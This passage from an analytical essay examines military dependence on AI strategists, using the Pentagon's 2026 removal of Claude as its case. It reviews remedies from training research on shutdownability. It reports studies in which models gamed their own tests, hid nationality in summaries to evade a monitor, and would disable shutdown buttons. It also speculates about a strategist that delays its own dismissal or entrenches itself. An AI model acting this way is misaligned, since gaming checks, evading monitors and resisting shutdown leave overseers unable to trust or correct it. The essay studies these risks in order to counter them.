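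On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March and required Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they used in their Pentagon work. The department said the designation was "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). But Central Command was by then using Claude against Iran, and Responsible Statecraft cited sources who said the military would keep using Claude until it found a replacement.

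According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The department had planned to finish by the end of August. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, that the military had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed that report and attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

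The courts did not stop the removal. The district court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. In a separate case about a designation under another law, the federal appeals court in Washington was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

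Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. No decision had appeared by early December, so the designation still stood.

### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But according to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, several of the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including for operations against Iran.

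Both accounts could be true. The sources may have seen Claude in the 10% of work that hadn't yet moved, or Michael may have meant that Maven's users had a replacement available, even if some hadn't switched. The June report of continued testing makes an early move less likely, though a move in June or July would still fit his words. Michael was defending the transition to reporters, so he had a reason to call it smooth, and outsiders can't check the anonymous sources' claims. The early October date for the end of all use is therefore more reliable than any date for Maven alone.

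"About 90%" is vague too, because Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. A department that moved nine small tools off the model but kept the most important one on it could still report 90%.

### What the exit cost included

The time it took is the best-documented difficulty of removing Claude, and the 220 days include some deliberate delay. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors in March for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026). A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were using Claude to build automated workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors were also unsure whether to commit to another company or keep the option of returning to Claude. The removal might have taken less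 time if everyone had believed the order was final.

The removal was also faster than some people expected. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department may have saved time by testing less. Kane and Chaudhry describe a new board that can waive many testing and contracting rules, and a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. They add that the department hasn't expanded its staff or facilities for evaluating models to match the number of vendors. If the department did test less, some of the difficulty of switching may appear later, as faults that operators discover in the replacements.

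After the order to remove Claude, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, where several prompts and workflows had been made with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One contractor complained that officers had only just become comfortable with AI when the order came. Saunders called the cost of replacement "substantial" but gave no total. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but that figure does not measure the cost of replacing Claude.

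It is less clear that the military ended up with worse models. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If he is right, the replacements had caught up with Claude or even overtaken it within six months, and most of the difficulty was in the transition itself. This is plausible because AI models improve quickly, but the only evidence is an official's summary of what users liked.

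Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which couldn't run custom agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

Two conditions made this exit easier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department wanted another supplier. The military also kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives, so it never had to fight without a language model. In the strait example, Plan B does so badly without the strategist because nothing comparable replaces it. If an enemy cut the network, the military would not have seven months to make the transition.

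Whether or not officials truly feared sabotage, the government couldn't act quickly on its own order to remove Claude. It designated Anthropic, the model's maker, a national security risk and then used the model in a war for months. If the fear was real, officials were tolerating a serious danger because they thought removing Claude at once would be worse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California inferred that the fear wasn't genuine, partly because the department had continued to seek a contract with Anthropic after the ban.

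### Why this was not self-entrenching advice

The public accounts contain no indication that Claude advised anyone to keep using it. Anthropic wrote the restrictions that caused the dispute, but it had no technical means to enforce them or see how the military used the model. People were reluctant to stop using Claude because they found it useful. Much of the dependence was therefore worthwhile, but it became harder to end because the department had cleared only one vendor.

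The workflows in Maven are the closest the case comes to self-entrenchment. A model that writes software can make itself harder to replace without recommending anything, for example by producing prompts that work well only with its own later versions. There is no sign that Claude Code favoured such designs, and developers usually tune their prompts to whichever model they have. A state could test how well the same workflows run on a rival model before it needs to switch.

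The case also doesn't show that people could have taken the work back from AI. The department replaced one AI model with others, and the return to Excel was a stopgap for particular tasks. If anything, going back to older methods is getting harder. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A headquarters that lost Maven would need those systems again, and people who remembered how to use them.

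### Would several vendors solve the problem?

Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any single model might fall behind its rivals. He wants the department to have several. This would address much of what made the 2026 removal slow, because other vendors would already be on the department's classified networks when the next one began. It should also weaken any one company's bargaining position. Several competing advisers may or may not give better advice.

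However, all of these models could still reach Maven's users through Palantir. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the government began outsourcing more of its technology and losing its capacity to build and maintain systems. They argue that the military has limited control over the models and data that guide its decisions because it mostly rents its AI.

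Toh and Mullins also doubt that the military has fully removed Claude, but this part of their argument is weaker because the reports they link to about the continuing struggle to remove it date from March. Their point about the platform doesn't depend on whether the removal is complete.

Leaving Palantir would probably be much harder than leaving Anthropic. Palantir says Maven can work with many models, and CSIS describes a catalogue from which Palantir's commercial customers can choose one. The platform that connects the data, maps and strike orders has no similar catalogue of replacements. In March the Pentagon also decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

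Maven has changed its main industrial partner once before. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. But Maven was then about a year old, so a new company had far less to inherit. Google's decision to leave, in which the Pentagon had no say, shows how a state might lose a supplier, but it is a weaker guide to how disruptive losing this one would be.

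Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI systems, especially the data. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and cost more, and they don't propose that the military stop buying commercial technology. Michael's remedy, a second AI vendor, helps when a model fails or its maker refuses the government's terms, while public engineers who understand the data could help the state move to another platform.

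More vendors also mean more models to check. If the department can't test eight companies' models thoroughly, it may choose among them by asking officers which they like best, as Michael did when he praised the replacements. Suppliers would then have good reason to train their models to win officers' approval.

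## What would keep the dependence reversible, and at what cost?

Testing a model more thoroughly before deployment would catch some problems, but it can't limit how much officers later rely on it. Oberman proves this for two kinds of check, then works out how much capping reliance or periodically resetting it would protect a state.

### Checks, caps and resets

Checking each message separately for how much it changes a user's behaviour wouldn't do much to limit dependence. Oberman considers a rule that caps this change at the user's current reliance, the share of decisions that already follow the advice. Every message would pass, because if officers follow the strategist in 20% of their decisions, no single message can change more than 20% of them. A tighter limit wouldn't help much, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the officers were about to do anyway.

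A check at deployment has a different weakness, which is that reliance can grow afterward. Inspectors might correctly certify that officers ignore the strategist, only for it to raise their reliance to 47% over the next three months, as in the approval model. Oberman proves that if reliance never fades, a patient enough adviser will eventually exceed any limit on the loss short of a total one, so a certificate issued at the start can't guarantee such a limit.

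A cap works better if nothing in the conversation can change it. In Oberman's main example, capping reliance at 20% guarantees users at least 80% of the value they could secure alone. The guarantee is weaker when decisions have lasting consequences, because one bad decision can do damage for many rounds. Oberman's general bound on the loss is ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the cap, and the most anyone could lose is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the bound is 400ε and the maximum loss is 20, so the bound is informative only if the cap is below 5%. The adviser also has reason to build reliance up to the cap.

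A cap also doesn't undo what has already happened. If a ministry follows the strategist on only a random 5% of its decisions, and the strategist recommends closing the staff college at every monthly review, there is a 64% chance that the college will have closed after 20 months. Tightening the cap then won't reopen it. A state would do better to keep decisions like this away from the strategist altogether.

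Periodically resetting reliance to zero removes the adviser's reason to build it, if the resets come often enough. In the main example, a message that builds reliance in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 of approval, then gains it about 0.01 in each later round, with later rounds counting for less (γ = 0.95). Those gains total 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, but over 16 rounds they total 0.102 and outweigh it. The 15-round limit depends heavily on numbers that nobody in a headquarters would know. If each such message built reliance twice as fast, only sessions of up to six rounds would be safe.

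At one briefing a day, 15 rounds take three working weeks. Wiping the strategist's memory every three weeks would erase its knowledge of the campaign. It also wouldn't be enough, because Oberman's reset applies to the officers' reliance, and the officers would remember how useful the strategist had been. Headquarters would have to take them off the system until the habit faded. Resets also fail if the developer keeps whichever version headquarters chooses to renew, because that choice rewards reliance across sessions.

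Capping the strategist's share of decisions would be an odd rule, since officers would have to reject some good advice just to stay under the limit. If the strategist's plans succeed 80% of the time and the staff's own plans 72%, restricting the strategist to 70% of plans lowers the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Dividing the work by subject makes more sense. The strategist might schedule aircraft and convoys, while officials write war aims, ceasefire terms and long-term force plans without it. Speed matters less in the officials' decisions, and mistakes are harder to reverse.

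However, Oberman points out that the people who enforce a cap also use the strategist. An official who asks it whether to make an exception has already weakened the cap, so it is safer to write the cap into law or build it into the strategist's network access.

Neither measure restores lost skill, so officers who stop deferring to the strategist after a reset may still be unable to write a good plan themselves.

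### Remedies from companies

Shleifer and Vishny expect firms to use simple rules where they can't judge a manager's strategy directly. Head offices often give each division a fixed investment budget and demand a higher return than the firm's money costs. These rules block some entrenching projects and save head office from arguing over each one with the manager who supplies the figures. They also slow investment, so the firm can see how a manager performs before committing more, but some good projects never get funded.

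A defence ministry could set a similar hurdle by requiring any plan that only the strategist can run to beat the best alternative by at least 3 points. That would rule out plan B for the strait even when withdrawal is so unlikely that B is the better choice. A strategist that makes its own forecasts could also clear the hurdle by exaggerating its plan's advantage. A fixed limit on how many commands may depend on such plans at once is harder to get around. If the limit is two of a state's six commands, the other four can still fight without the strategist, but the state will sometimes have to turn down an excellent third plan.

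Firms can also choose their managers with entrenchment in mind. Shleifer and Vishny observe that when a board chooses a chief executive, it chooses a set of abilities and therefore the kind of projects that will follow. The railroad's board could have appointed someone more committed to shareholders than to railroads. A ministry comparing two AI models with equal records might prefer the one that writes good plans for human staffs over the one that excels only in campaigns too fast for them. It could also compare their results on the paired test. But these comparisons are a poor guide to later versions that the supplier installs.

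Shleifer and Vishny's last remedy is to give managers some job security or generous severance pay, so that they have less need to entrench themselves. A state could similarly promise to pay the supplier its full fee even if the state removed the model early. This would weaken the supplier's commercial reason to make its model hard to replace, but also its reason to improve the model.

Researchers have studied compensating an AI system for shutdown by giving it the reward it would have expected from continuing to run. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how easily this can fail. If the compensation is calculated only from the point where people could switch the system off, the system may still gain by never reaching that point. A strategist might accept dismissal at its annual review but find good reasons to postpone the review. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a version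 of this compensation can work, but the proof assumes that people stay vigilant and remain able to shut the system down. A state that depended heavily on its strategist might no longer meet either condition.

### What a headquarters could do

The state can apply rules about plans that depend on the strategist only if it can identify those plans. The most direct way is to ask, every time, for the best plan that the staff could run alone. When the ministry compares the two plans, it can mark down the strategist's plan by the extra loss the state would suffer if the strategist were withdrawn, multiplied by the chance of withdrawal. Network engineers and contract lawyers, not the strategist, should estimate that chance.

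A state could require every briefing to include a fallback plan that doesn't rely on the AI strategist. The state's own staff would have to write it, because if the strategist wrote both plans, a weak fallback would make the plan that relies on the strategist look good. Writing the fallback takes time, and a staff that has stopped planning will write a weak one.

A rival AI model could write the alternative instead, or criticise the strategist's plan. Rivals help most with mistakes that only one model makes. If two models each wrongly approve a bad plan 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both approve it only 4% of the time. If half of those mistakes come from a shared bias, both approve it about 11% of the time. Current models share a bias toward AI, so a second model offers less protection against plans that overrate AI. Having eight vendors protects the Pentagon better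 against losing a supplier than against this kind of advice.

Recorded reasoning makes an AI strategist easier to replace, because a successor can see what each unit is supposed to be doing and why. However, a model's account of its reasons may be misleading, as in the giraffe experiment. A headquarters can check whether the records are usable by handing them to a staff team or a rival model mid-exercise and timing the takeover. If it takes four days, the records aren't good enough for a campaign in which orders change every hour.

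Exercises without AI give officers practice and measure the replacement gap. They can reveal a large gap in fairly few runs. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 34 runs of each plan to tell a fallback that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 72% of the time. But a staff that knows the date will prepare, and may choose an easy plan that has little to do with the one it would use in war. The exercises should therefore come at short notice and start from the current plan, with the AI strategist switched off halfway through. Holding them for one week a quarter would take up nearly 8% of the staff's year.

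Exercises can't make up for planners never having learned the work, so the state also needs posts in which officers plan without AI. If a fifth of the staff leaves each year and half the newcomers have served in such a post, the share with that experience settles at 50% instead of falling toward zero. For plan A in the strait, this would keep the long-run fallback at 61% rather than 50%. But if commanders never use the plans these officers make, ambitious officers will avoid the posts, and the fallback will be largely nominal. Giving the officers some real operations to plan would help, but they would plan those operations less well than they would with AI.

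### Changing the strategist's training

Institutional measures limit the damage that a strategist's incentives can do. A developer might instead try to remove those incentives.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a system on one step at a time. An overseer scores each step partly by how useful it looks for the future, so the system can still learn long plans that make sense to the overseer. The system gains nothing from a step that only makes later rewards easier to earn.

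In one experiment, a Google model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its scores rose while its programs did badly on stricter tests that it hadn't written. The MONA version earned lower scores but wrote better programs. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA training.

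For a strategist, the method amounts to setting γ to zero in the approval model. It wouldn't prevent flattery, which earns approval in a single step. Officers who liked AI-run plans would also keep rewarding them. The overseer's score must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based the score on how a frozen model later decided each loan, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

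A military developer would therefore have to stop training the strategist on the results of whole simulated campaigns, though that training may be what makes the strategist good. Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because the system won't learn brilliant moves that its overseers can't understand. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they thought too limited to justify that loss.

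*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing an agent's reason to stay in place by training it to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer a good outcome to a bad one if it is shut down on Tuesday in both, but it has no preference between an outcome in which it is shut down on Tuesday and one in which it is shut down on Friday, however good either is. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent never gives anything up just to change when it is shut down. In terms of the condition *r*Δ > *k*, such a strategist would ignore *r* and so give up nothing to keep its post.

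In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay their shutdown. An agent received less reward when it repeated a running time, so it learned to vary its choice and to collect what it could whether or not it delayed shutdown. On new grids, agents from two training algorithms collected 74% and 75% of the value available in the time they had chosen. Those scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained with ordinary rewards.

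Neutrality, which is 1 when an agent chooses evenly between two running times, was 0.75 and 0.77. A language model choosing between written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. According to a forum summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the trained agents were also significantly less likely to make sacrifices to influence when they were shut down in unfamiliar tests. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were far simpler than planning a war.

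Thornley also describes a case much like plan B. An agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only off switch. The agent has no preference for staying on, but nobody can now turn it off. Thornley suggests providing several switches, so that a plan is unlikely to block them all by chance. This works less well for a strategist, because even if officials have a dozen ways to dismiss it, every one would leave scattered units that nobody else can coordinate.

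*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the main arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and warns that some remedies substantially reduce performance. An agent that cares about human preferences could take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that something is wrong and comply, much as a dog drops food when told to. But obedience wouldn't solve the state's problem if the strategist's earlier advice had already made shutdown too damaging to order.

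Tests of obedience have the same limitation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent's earlier work and checks whether the agent stops. Such a test could screen out a strategist that ignored its dismissal, but not one that recommended plan B too often.

A more ambitious approach makes human power the system's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many different goals they could reliably achieve. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each choice works only half the time, their power falls to zero under the paper's preferred setting, which favours reliability. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot that didn't know what a person wanted learned to fetch a key, unlock a door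 and step out of the way.

A strategist with this goal would try to preserve the state's options, but it would count its own help among them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a system with a pause button and a button that destroys it, and finds that the system would usually disable the destroy button. It would leave the pause button working unless people seemed too likely to use one of the buttons, or gained too much from its help. This last condition is very close to the replacement gap, so the system might disable the pause button when people depended on it most.

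Heitzig and Potham suggest that dependence might be reduced by making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against human power. An AI strategist built this way would have to allow for its own failure when comparing plans. They report no experiment on this adjustment.

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, says that Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and should foster only the kind of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The second principle comes close to distinguishing worthwhile reliance from the kind that self-entrenching advice creates. But people within a state may disagree about which reliance to endorse, and a general who likes a plan may accept a dependence that the next government regrets.

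The principle about power would rarely apply to a strategist, because officials authorise each plan that enlarges its role. A version of the model built for the military might also follow different principles. Claude Fable 5's selective citing of papers about a job at Anthropic suggests that written principles may not remove every bias.

### The case for accepting dependence

A state that adopts these safeguards may lose a war to one that doesn't. Suppose two evenly matched states have equally good AI strategists. One lets its strategist revise the plan every hour, while the other waits for officers to write an alternative and sends part of its staff away to practise without AI. Even a small delay could matter a great deal if the opponent exploits it, and a lost war can be as hard to reverse as any dependence. Officers planning without AI may also be of little use against an enemy that revises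 its plans hourly, so the state might do better to buy a second AI system and more secure networks.

Dependence is also normal for states. Most NATO members have no nuclear weapons and rely on allies to deter a nuclear attack. Many armed forces fly aircraft that they couldn't maintain for long without foreign parts. Their governments accept the risk because standing alone would be worse or unaffordable. A small state with few experienced planners may gain the most from an AI strategist, and it never had much independence to lose. Even skilled human planners may give a government no choice, as the German general staff did in 1914 when it told the Kaiser that there was only one plan.

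These are good reasons not to apply every safeguard everywhere. But the comparison with allies and suppliers is limited. An AI strategist can recommend operations that increase the need for it, which a satellite can't do. A state can stockpile spare parts, but planning skill fades if nobody uses it. An enemy can also choose when to strike. If a state's plans would collapse without its strategist, the enemy has a strong reason to attack the network, so a large replacement gap can make withdrawal more likely as well as more damaging.

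The argument about speed is strong for hourly decisions but weak for slow ones, such as setting war aims or the size of the planning staff. Peacetime exercises don't slow a campaign, though they take money and staff time.

Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends mainly on three quantities: the chance *q* that the state has to withdraw the strategist, the amount *c* by which the safeguard lowers the chance of success while the strategist is working, and the amount *f* by which it raises that chance if the strategist is gone. The safeguard improves the overall chance of success when *qf* > (1 − *q*)*c*, that is, when *q* > *c*/(*c* + *f*).

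| Success lost while the strategist works (*c*) | Success added if it is gone (*f*) | Worthwhile if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 20 points | 2.4% |
| 2 points | 20 points | 9.1% |
| 2 points | 5 points | 28.6% |

A safeguard that loses half a point in normal use but gains 20 after a withdrawal is worth having even if withdrawal is quite unlikely. One that loses 2 points and gains only 5 is worth having only if the chance of withdrawal is so high that few governments would accept it in the first place. The value of *f* also depends on why the strategist is gone. A rival model could take over within hours if a supplier pulled out, but it would add nothing if an enemy cut the network that both models ran on. Officers who could plan without AI would help in either case, though less than a rival model would if the network still worked.
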